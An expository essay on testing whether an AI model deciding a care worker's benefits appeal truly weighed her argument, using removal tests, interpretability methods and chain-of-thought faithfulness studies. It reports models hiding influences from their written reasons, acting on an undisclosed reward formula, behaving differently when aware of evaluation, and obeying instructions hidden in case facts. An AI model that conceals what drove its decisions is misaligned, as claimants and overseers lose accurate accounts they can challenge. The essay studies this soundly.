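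An agency should therefore use these scores to find passages worth testing, then run the full removal test on them with the model that decides its cases. AttriBoT's smaller model can help find the passages, but its results are not evidence about the model that refused the appeal. If the deciding model's vendor reveals neither the model's internals nor its probabilities, plain reruns may be the only option.

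### From the model's tendency to the decision in the file

The removal test measures what the model tends to do with a file, but the care worker received only one draft, and what we can infer about that draft depends on whether she won. If we ran the model 100 times with the staffing argument, and paired each run with one that left the argument out but used the same random draws, the invented rates would give 62 successful appeals with the argument and 31 without it. At most 31 of the 62 successful runs can have a successful partner, so at least 31 would have been refusals without the argument. If she won, there was therefore at least an even chance that the argument made the difference. If she lost, the test shows that the argument improved her chances, but not that the model gave it any weight in the draft that refused her appeal.

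A deletion may also create a file that no claimant would have written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. If the agency deletes "I complained twice in writing" but leaves "nobody answered either letter", the model may refuse the appeal because a document seems to be missing. A person should read each edited file before the agency runs the model on it. The agency can be more confident in the result if replacing the argument with neutral text has the same effect as deleting it.

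The measured effect is also specific to this file. The staffing argument added 0.31 when a colleague had confirmed the manager's threat, and it might add more or less without that evidence. If the employer later produces an inspection report, the agency has to run the test again.

Nobody can run this test on a human referee, because the referee cannot forget the complaint and a second referee who never saw it would have different habits. Researchers can give two versions of a case to large groups of judges and compare the averages, but that measures the argument's effect on the group, not on the judge who signed the decision. On this one point, an agency can have better evidence about its model than any court has about a person. But that evidence covers only the draft, because nobody can rerun the referee's part of the decision.

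## What a model's internal activity can show about an argument's effect

Removing an argument and rerunning the appeal shows whether the outcome changes, but not what the model did with the argument. This limitation matters most to a claimant who would lose either way. If the care worker's appeal fails with or without the staffing argument, the model may have weighed the argument or ignored it. Testing a stronger version of the argument helps to distinguish these possibilities, but she never submitted that version.

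Interpretability researchers study what models compute internally, and they can apply their methods to the draft she actually received. If the agency saved the file and everything the model wrote, it can feed both back into the same version of the model, which will recompute almost identical activations.

Finding the argument in those activations would not show that the model used it. The activations represent the staffing argument if someone could work out from them what she argued. The model uses that representation if changing it would change the decision or the decision's probability. The activations probably also reflect her short sentences, which should make no difference to her appeal.

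### Finding the argument with a probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts one fact from a model's activations. An agency could build one to detect whether a claimant complained to her employer in writing:

1. Collect several hundred files, half from claimants who complained in writing and half from claimants who did not.
2. Run the model on each file and save the activations at one layer, for example at the last token before the model starts to write.
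3. Fit a set of weights that predicts which half each file came from.
4. Test the weights on new files.

The formula is

P(complained in writing) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

If the probe classifies 95 percent of new files correctly, and the care worker's file too, the information was probably still present when the model began its draft. But the probe may have learned a shortcut, such as detecting only the word "letter" if every claimant who complained in writing used it. The agency should therefore include files in which the employer wrote letters and the claimant never complained. Even a sound probe cannot show that the model used the information.

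A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which answer a model would eventually give to a multiple-choice question. Ordinary linear probes, which use activations from one token at a time, did little better than guessing. An attention probe, which learns which tokens matter and combines their activations, succeeded.

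A probe may also become less accurate when the prompt changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, trained probes to predict how strongly a small model leaned towards "yes" or "no". The predictions of a probe trained and tested on the same prompt format correlated with the true values at about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. For a probe trained on other formats and tested on a reworded prompt, the correlation was about 0.4. An agency that rewrites its instructions to the model would have to check its probes again.

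### Reading the verdict before the model writes it

The logit lens needs no training. A model's last step turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token, and the logit lens applies that step early, to activations from a middle layer:

P = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here W is the table of numbers the model uses to compute its final scores, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose that, just before the verdict, layer 40 of 60 gives "denied" a probability of 0.80 and "allowed" 0.15. Refusal was then apparently the more likely verdict two thirds of the way through the model's computation. The agency could compare runs with and without the staffing argument to find the layer at which they begin to differ.

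The method can misread middle layers because they need not store information in the form the last step expects. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, corrects for this by averaging measurements of how small changes in a middle layer affect later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. Their version was better at detecting the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although they present the result as preliminary.

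Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the model's actual output probabilities. At each point before the model states its verdict, they calculate how likely it would be to continue with the words of each possible verdict. For an appeal, the formula would be

δ = ln P(allowed) − ln P(denied)

If these are the only two verdicts, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)), where δ is the gap d from the earlier explanation of sampling, with the sign reversed.

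The agency could calculate δ after every sentence of the model's reasoning. Suppose it is −3 before the model discusses the thirty residents and −1 afterwards. The claimant's provisional chance has risen from 5 to 27 percent, which is evidence that the discussion helped her even if the model goes on to refuse the appeal. The removal test can't provide such evidence about a single draft, because it measures the model's tendency over many drafts. But δ doesn't show whether the model responded to the passage's legal content or to its distressing language. The value can also depend on how the outcome is worded, since "the appeal is allowed" and "the claimant is eligible" may give different results.

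### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a representation. It takes activations from a run with the argument and inserts them into a run without it. Both versions of the file need the same number of tokens, so the agency could replace the staffing argument with the equally long passage about parking described earlier:

1. Run the file with the staffing argument, save the activations and calculate δ at the verdict.
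2. Run the file with the parking passage and calculate δ again.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the activations for a few chosen tokens at one layer with those saved from the first run.
4. Measure how far δ moves back towards its value in the first run.

The result is usually a share:

share recovered = (δ patched − δ without) / (δ with − δ without)

For simplicity, suppose the model gives its verdict without reasoning first. The earlier success rate of 0.62 for the staffing argument gives a δ of 0.49, and the rate of 0.33 for the parking passage gives a δ of −0.71. If inserting the activations for "I complained twice in writing" raises δ from −0.71 to 0.25, those activations recover (0.25 + 0.71) / (0.49 + 0.71), or 80 percent of the argument's effect.

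This would be much better evidence than a successful probe, because the agency would have changed the representation and seen the verdict's probability change. It could then insert activations from a file in which she complained only once. If those recover just as much of the probability, the second complaint may not affect the verdict. If her appeal was refused, the agency could insert activations from a file with three months of complaints into the run on her own file. If that reverses the refusal, the model does take the history of complaints into account, and hers was too short to win.

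The agency should also do the reverse swap, putting activations from the parking passage into the run with the staffing argument. If the verdict does not change, the model may still have used the complaints, because it may already have copied that information to other tokens. So overdetermination can occur inside a model as well as between arguments.

A representation that researchers can read easily may still be hard to use to control a model. In a small pilot experiment, Zhang and colleagues adjusted a model's activations to push δ up or down. The shifts were small, the favoured answer rarely changed, and the written answer did not reliably change. They may have intervened at the wrong layer or with too little force, so the model could still have been using the information. But the failure is a good reason not to treat an accurate probe as proof that the information it reads influences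 the answer.

### Tracing the route from an argument to the verdict

Patching tests one place at a time, whereas an attribution graph estimates many influences at once. To make one, researchers can first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of features:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a fixed pattern of activations and each a is the strength of that pattern at the current token. Only a few strengths are above zero at any one time. People can often give a feature a name, such as "a number ending in 91", by looking at the texts that activate it. The researchers then estimate each feature's effect on later features and on the output:

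contribution ≈ strength of the feature × change in the output score per unit of strength

The graph shows the largest contributions as arrows, from the input to the chosen word of the output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case that resembles a decision-maker disregarding evidence. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The graph showed features for "ends with 91" active while the model was still reading the question. When it wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's result, but more strongly on its own earlier calculation.

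Claude was right to reject the tool's answer, but it should have mentioned the conflict. Someone who saw only the output might have thought Claude never read the result. A graph of the care worker's appeal could similarly show whether the model took her argument into account. It might show a path from her written complaints to "the employer knew", which raised the score for "allowed", and a stronger path from "she never asked for a day shift" to "denied". That would be good evidence that the argument counted in her favour but was outweighed.

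Such a graph only partly explains one word of one draft. The features leave out some of what the activations contain, and people choose the features' names. The contributions are estimated from small changes, so they may poorly predict the effect of removing a whole argument. The agency should therefore check an important path by changing its features and running the model again.

### Translating activations into words

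Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

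error = average of ‖h − h′‖²

where h is the original list and h′ the reconstruction. The researchers then compare this error with that of a crude method that always guesses the average activations:

score = 1 − error / error of the crude method

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the activations, whether or not the descriptions are true. The researchers therefore tested whether the descriptions matched anything the model used. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of its activations at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then converted the original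 and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change to the activations.

An agency could try the same with the care worker's file by changing "she complained in writing" to "she never complained" in a description and seeing whether her chance of success falls. A fall would suggest the description had captured something the model relied on.

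Without such a check, a description is weak evidence, because these tools sometimes produce false statements. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description of a short rhyme about a carrot mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", although the rhyme contained nothing like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

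This is awkward for legal use because the staffing argument depends on details: one worker, thirty residents and two written complaints. If the description of the model's activity at the word "denied" mentions unsafe staffing, the topic was probably still active when the model refused the appeal. If the description adds that the employer ignored two letters, the tool may have guessed that from what such cases usually involve. A reader can check statements about the file against the file itself, but can't check a statement like "the model considers the notice too short" in a similar way.

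The descriptions are more useful for suggesting what to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, descriptions of its activations kept referring to Russian, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. If descriptions of a benefits model's activations kept referring to a claimant's nationality, the agency could remove that detail from the file and rerun the appeal.

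### When a model settles on its answer

Several research groups have used these methods to find out when a model's answer stops changing. Their results are evidence about whether the answer is settled before the model writes its reasons.

Boppana and colleagues studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each model's reasoning at many points and predicted its final answer in three ways: they used an attention probe on the activations, forced the model to answer immediately, and had another language model check whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer. They used two sets of questions, one that mostly tested recall and one that required difficult scientific reasoning.

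On the easier questions, the probe could often predict the answer long before the reader of the text could. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 percent at every step. The researchers call such reasoning performative, and measure it by the difference in how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the hard ones, where the two improved at almost the same rate. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 on the easier questions and 0.227 on the hard ones.

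Some of the written reasoning was genuine. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about half as common in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout as in other responses. When one response about a line of Python code brought up a rule change between versions of the language, the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. But the researchers found no consistent order between changes in the text and changes in the probe's reading, so a phrase like "on reflection" does not reliably mark when a model changed its mind.

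Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability p of its preferred answer. The sentence with the largest increase,

pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

marks what they call the commitment boundary. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept only cases in which the reasoning had made the model much more confident. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged abruptly. That model reached the boundary 43 to 68 percent of the way through its reasoning, depending on the type of question, while Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after only 13 to 23 percent.

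Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often held one answer with some confidence and then replaced it, so it was considering real alternatives. To see whether the text after the boundary mattered, the researchers altered numbers in the model's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer 95 percent of the time when they altered 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, and 61 percent of the time when they altered 20 percent of those before it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they altered the earlier numbers they also deleted everything after the boundary, where the model might have noticed and corrected the errors.

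Zhang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, simple sums to answer briefly, ending with a yes-or-no verdict. They counted the model as committed once one verdict had a probability of at least 88 percent and remained the more likely one until the model stated it. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, in answers where the verdict appeared after 37 to 54 tokens. The gap was shorter in a stricter repeat of the experiment. The model also committed early to wrong answers, so early commitment doesn't indicate that a decision is correct.

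They also point out a problem for an agency that runs its model at a temperature of zero. If the agency restarts the model halfway through a draft, the model should write the same second half again. Getting the same verdict therefore doesn't show when the model settled on it, so they measured probabilities instead.

The two larger studies disagree about what causes early commitment. Boppana and colleagues attribute it mainly to easy questions, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more. An agency would therefore have to measure early commitment in its own model, on its own appeals. Both studies also used questions with one right answer, which are very different from the question of whether a worker had good cause to resign.

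Very little research has applied these methods to legal arguments. *Cited but Not Consulted* pairs the logit lens with swapped legal authorities and is, to its authors' knowledge, the first attempt to track when a model commits to an answer in legal reasoning. The paper suggests activation patching as a more direct test but does not run it. Nobody seems to have traced, for a realistic appeal, how a party's argument affects a model's internal activity and, through it, the verdict.

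### Whether early commitment means a closed mind

A model that reaches a verdict before it writes its reasons may still have considered the arguments, including the one about staffing, because it processes the whole file before it writes the first word. A human referee can also see quickly that a claimant earned too little to qualify. A provisional verdict counts against a model only if no argument could change it.

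The agency can check this by measuring the provisional verdict on different versions of the file. The table gives invented figures for three models. Each percentage is the chance that the appeal succeeds.

| Model | As she filed it, before any reasoning | As she filed it, at the verdict | Three months of complaints and an inspector's finding, before any reasoning | Three months of complaints and an inspector's finding, at the verdict |
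|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the argument while reading | 12% | 12% | 73% | 73% |
| Weighs the argument while reasoning | 5% | 12% | 5% | 73% |
| Ignores the argument | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The model that weighs the argument while reading and the one that ignores it both reach a decision before they start to write. Measuring only when they decide would make them look equally unresponsive to argument, although a better argument would have changed only the first model's decision.

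A model might also settle on a decision before it finishes reading. Suppose the agency's refusal letter comes first in the file and δ drops to −4 right after it. People form preliminary views too, so the drop alone is not a fault, but it becomes one if no later document, however strong, can raise δ again. The agency could test this by adding an inspector's report at the end of the file.

The same reasoning applies to a commitment that forms while the model is writing. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers after the boundary, gpt-oss-20b gave a different answer 28 percent of the time. Some answers may have changed because the edits altered the model's restatement of its final answer, but the result suggests that a settled answer can still change. Zhang and colleagues also warn that early commitment does not prove the later text irrelevant. An agency could test this by inserting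 a new fact into the second half of the model's reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes.

Early commitment weakens one argument for making a model write reasons, the point in *Vavilov* that drafting reasons disciplines the decision-maker. If a model's later reasoning seldom changes its verdict, writing that reasoning provides little discipline.

### What limits these methods today

Most agencies could not use these methods on the model that decides their cases, because probes, patching, attribution graphs and activation descriptions all require access to the model's internals. The three commitment studies were possible because anyone can download the models they used. Nevada's appeals tool comes from Google. A customer who reaches a model only through a vendor's interface can at best obtain word probabilities, which may be enough to calculate δ. For anything more, the vendor would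 have to examine its own product, since examining a similar open model is no substitute.

Activation descriptions also take a lot of computation to produce. The tool writes hundreds of tokens for each list of activations it reads. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer's activations for every token of an 80,000-token file would take 24 million tokens. The agency would have to choose a few places to examine, such as the last words before the verdict, and it might miss the place where the argument had its effect.

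Interventions can also put a model into a state that no real file would produce, because activations patched from another file may conflict with the rest of the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make Claude end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", they succeeded about half the time, and some lines were garbled. If patching the staffing argument has no effect, the patch may have failed. If it has a large effect, the agency should check that an ordinary change to the text has a similar effect.

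The model may also recognise that it is being tested and decide differently as a result, so an agency that tests its model on heavily edited appeals should make them as realistic as possible. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude's activations indicated awareness of being evaluated on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of the real conversations it examined, though these descriptions can be wrong.

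An agency also should not expect a full account of a decision soon. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith and others described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

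A claimant wants to know whether one argument influenced one decision, which requires much less than a full account. Lindsey notes that investigations of misbehaving models often depend on a similar question about what drove a model's choice. For now, an agency with access to its model's internals should use them to supplement the removal test. It could use a probe or a description to find where the staffing argument might matter, patch the activations there, and confirm the result by editing the file itself. Such evidence may become more necessary, because Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

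## Whether the written reasons report what drove the decision

A claimant is unlikely to see a model's activations or a table of rerun appeals. The care worker sees two pages of written reasons, and she may also get the chain of thought the model wrote before its answer, if the agency saved it. Either text can be unfaithful in two ways.

An omitted influence changes the decision but does not appear in the written reasons. Suppose the file contains a supervisor's note that the office has allowed too many appeals this month. The note leads the model to refuse the appeal, but the draft discusses only staffing. An idle reason appears in the draft but does not affect the decision. The draft might count the employee's short service against her, although the model would have been just as likely to refuse her after ten years in the job.

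A draft can both omit something that influenced the decision and include reasons that had no effect on it. Researchers test for omissions by adding something to the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They test whether the stated reasons had an effect by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Planting a hint

The usual test for omitted influences has four steps:

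1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning admits using the hint.

The result is a simple ratio:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits using the hint / all switched answers

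*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others. In one version, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead justified the wrong option as if the models had chosen it on the merits.

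Those models wrote only short explanations. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought, which leave more room to mention an influence. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed using the hint only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. They also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had started from the 4 and worked backwards. A model could write a decision in the same way, starting from a refusal and then looking for a reason to reject the staffing complaint.

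More recent results are better but vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning disclosed this in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including more explicit hints, a change in the model, and a looser standard used by the judge model. Classifying the same answers differently raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. A disclosure rate therefore depends partly on the test, and an agency should not quote one from a paper as if it were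 a property of its model.

The disclosure rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models disclosed using a stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, following a professor 53.9 percent of the time, and following an answer they were told they had chosen in an earlier conversation 35.5 percent of the time. An appeal file contains a similar hint, the agency's original refusal. If that refusal sways the deciding model, the draft may well not mention it.

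Where the acknowledgment appears matters just as much to a claimant. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split. In 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought 55.4 percent of the time, only in the answer 0.5 percent of the time, and in neither 11.8 percent of the time.

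Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the admission. That is possible, but answers to multiple-choice questions are often brief, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Neither reason would excuse an omission from a decision letter, because its purpose is to explain the result. An agency should therefore keep the chain of thought along with the draft. Many vendors show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which could leave out the sentence that discloses the influence.

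### Whether silence about a hint proves anything

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A model's computation involves billions of numbers, and any account in a few paragraphs has to omit most of it. They ran the test on three small models, and it classed at least 80 percent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. When they replaced those chains of thought with three dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 percent changed in one. The text had therefore contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

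They also had each model answer each question 128 times. If n of the answers switched to the hinted option and c of those admitted using the hint, the chance that at least one of k such answers admits it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model's chance rose to nearly 90 percent at 16 answers, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. When the hint was a tag in the question's metadata or a black square beside an option, extra attempts hardly helped. So a model sometimes omits an influence by chance, and sometimes omits it almost every time.

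A hint can also affect a decision through reasoning that never mentions it. The supervisor's note might lead the model to write at length about how soon the care worker left after complaining, and that passage might contribute to the refusal. What the draft included would be accurate, but it would leave out why the model gave her timing so much attention.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false, but that does little to help the care worker. She receives one draft, not sixteen, and if it leaves out the note, she cannot object that the office's monthly totals are irrelevant to her case. An omission is serious if it hides an influence she could have challenged, but not if it only leaves out that the model attended to a comma.

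Real files seldom contain a hint about which answer to give, which is another weakness of the hint test. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore used no hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no, and asked 15 models each question ten times. They looked for pairs where a model did far better on one version than on the other, and where its mistakes matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

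Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. It usually answered no to both. It correctly compared hemispheres for the first question, but for the second it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, and the problem is visible only when they are compared. The share of such contradictory pairs ranged from 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, so some cases may not be rationalisations.

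An agency could easily repeat this test by asking the model in some runs whether the care worker had good cause to leave, and in others whether she left without good cause. If the model tends to answer no to both, the wording of the question is influencing the outcome, and the drafts are unlikely to list that among their reasons.

### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed the main tests for whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In other runs, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. They also gave the model rows of dots in place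 of reasoning, which did not improve its accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from the extra computation.

Free-flowing prose is hard to edit precisely, because a model may state the same point elsewhere. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used tasks in which a model first fills in something more rigid, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule turns it into a decision. They tested 12 models on grading chemistry answers, checking claims, checking statements against tables, and predicting what a program will output. For each task they recorded two figures:

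- how often the model's decision matched its own checklist or other intermediate work;
- how often it matched both before and after the researchers edited that work.

In three of the four tasks, models' decisions matched their own checklists both before and after the edit less often than they matched before it, by about 18 to 23 percentage points on average. When models checked claims, their decisions matched about 72 percent of the time before the edit, but only about 49 percent of the time both before and after it. A reader who saw only the original checklist and decision would have overestimated how often the checklist produced the decision.

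The models relied on the checklist mostly when they needed it. The strongest models lost only 6 to 13 points on chemistry grading, where the grade is a weighted sum of the checklist items. Qwen3 32B, one of the larger models, fell from 66 to 24 percent on predicting a program's output, which a capable model can work out from the program alone. Firmer instructions to follow the edited checklist produced small, inconsistent gains. Models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. A referee who corrects an entry in a model's checklist therefore can't assume that the redrafted decision will reflect the correction.

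Some of these failures are not faults. If someone changes a checklist entry to say that the care worker never complained, but her two letters are still in the file, a model that sticks to its decision may be following the evidence. Somov and colleagues measure whether the checklist controls the decision, not whether the decision is right.

They also found that the gap fell below 3 points in most cases when the model passed its checklist to a separate program that computed the decision. An agency could use this method to decide whether she had good cause, with entries for whether the conditions were unsafe, whether she told her employer, and whether the employer had a fair chance to respond. If the program refuses an appeal whenever the last entry is "no", the agency can truthfully say that this entry produced the refusal. But it still would not know what led the model to enter "no". A fixed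 checklist may also have no place for an argument its designers did not foresee, which was the main fault of the older scoring systems.

### Naming the law and depending on it

The study closest to a legal decision is *Cited but Not Consulted*, which tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four legal datasets, with about 30 cases per condition. The researchers prompted each model to name the statute, precedent or clause it relied on. They then swapped that authority for another, kept the facts the same, and checked whether the verdict changed.

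| Dataset | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed | Verdict changed where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR: did a state violate this article of the European Convention? | One article for another, such as private life for torture | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| SCOTUS: does this US Supreme Court opinion concern this area of law? | One area for another | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
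| ContractNLI: does this confidentiality agreement contain this term? | One term for another | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD: which of five holdings fits this excerpt? | The precedent's name for "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% | Does not apply |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their outputs, which is much more consistent than the changes in their verdicts. The paper infers that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. Neither the 70-billion-parameter model nor a version trained for legal reasoning closed the gap. (The models also often obeyed instructions hidden in the case facts, which is a separate weakness.)

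The inference about naming is sound. The prompt supplied the authority and told the model to name it, so naming it shows little more than that the model followed an instruction. It is harder to say how often the verdicts failed to depend on the law.

The CaseHOLD figures are the lowest, but they are also the weakest evidence. The researchers replaced only the name of the precedent in the excerpt, so the correct holding stayed the same, and a change of verdict may even be a mistake. A lawyer who read the excerpt with the name blacked out should give the same answer. The researchers accept that the citation may have been redundant rather than ignored.

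In the other three datasets, an unchanged verdict can also be correct, because two authorities may support the same result. Prison guards who beat a detainee and read his letters may violate both the ban on torture and the right to private life. The last column of the table therefore includes only cases in which the two correct answers differ. A perfect model would change its verdict in all of these cases, and these models did so in between a fifth and two thirds of them.

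Even so, 100 percent is too strict a standard for models that make mistakes. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and its errors on the two questions are independent. Its verdicts will then differ when it gets both right or both wrong:

expected rate of change = a² + (1 − a)²

Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9 percent of the European cases it answered in the main sample, so its verdict should change about 80 percent of the time. It changed 48 percent of the time, which suggests that the verdict often depended too little on which article the model was asked about. Llama-3.1-8B was right 69 percent of the time, which gives an expected rate of 57 percent. Its actual rate was 53 percent, so ordinary mistakes could explain nearly all of its shortfall from 100 percent.

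Some of the verdict changes were probably noise. When the researchers reworded the question in European cases without changing its meaning, 13.8 to 23.3 percent of verdicts changed. They did not try this on other cases. A placeholder authority with no legal standing changed 10.0 to 51.7 percent of verdicts, but some of those changes may not be noise, because "no violation" may be the right verdict when the article does not exist. The samples are also small. One model's rate of 33.3 percent has a 95 percent interval from 14.8 to 51.9, and the contract subset has at most 12 cases per model.

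For the care worker, the study's most important limit is that it changed the authorities rather than a party's arguments. Swapping one article for another changes the question the model has to answer, whereas deleting her staffing complaint changes only the facts. A model might handle one change badly and the other well, so the study gives good reason to distrust citations as proof but does not show that models disregard what claimants tell them.

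### "We considered the claimant's second argument"

The care worker's draft says that the office considered her concerns about staffing, "but they do not amount to good cause". It does not say that those concerns changed the outcome, so it may be true even if deleting them would leave the outcome the same. The important questions are whether the model was open to the argument and whether the argument failed for the reason the draft gives.

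The agency could investigate both by rerunning edited versions of her file.

| Finding | What it suggests about the draft |
|---|---|
| Three months of complaints would have won the appeal | The model probably did take the complaints into account |
| No staffing argument, however strong, changes the refusal, although nothing else in the file rules out her claim | The claim to have considered the argument is empty |
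| Stronger staffing arguments succeed only if she had also asked for a day shift | The draft leaves out the ground on which she lost |
| Removing the supervisor's note turns many refusals into successes | The sentence may be true, but the reasons omit an influence |

In the closer version of her appeal, the model refuses 76 of 200 runs. If adding the supervisor's note raised this to 120, the note would account for about 44 refusals, although nobody could tell which ones. If only 12 of the 120 drafts mentioned the note, at least 32 of the refusals it caused would not disclose it. The sentence about staffing could appear in all 120 drafts, in which case it would not help anyone identify those refusals.

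To check whether a written reason affected the decision, the agency could edit the chain of thought. For example, it could change "one week was too short for the employer to respond" to say that a week was long enough, delete everything after it, and let the model continue from there repeatedly. If the model then allows the appeal much more often, the original sentence probably contributed to the refusal. If the model still refuses, the refusal may rest on another ground, or the model may have corrected the new sentence because it conflicts with the file. Reading the continuation should help to show which. This test would not work on a draft that opens with the refusal, because the model wrote the outcome before the reasons.

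If the model were asked whether it considered the argument, its reply would be a new piece of text that could have the same faults as its written reasons. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had combined an estimate of the total with remembered sums. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

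### When written reasoning is good evidence

Written reasoning can still be informative. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the steps must contribute to the answer. The algebra problems in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues come close to this. The model got 28 percent of them right without written reasoning and 43 percent with it, and cutting or corrupting the text changed more answers on these problems than on any other task tested.

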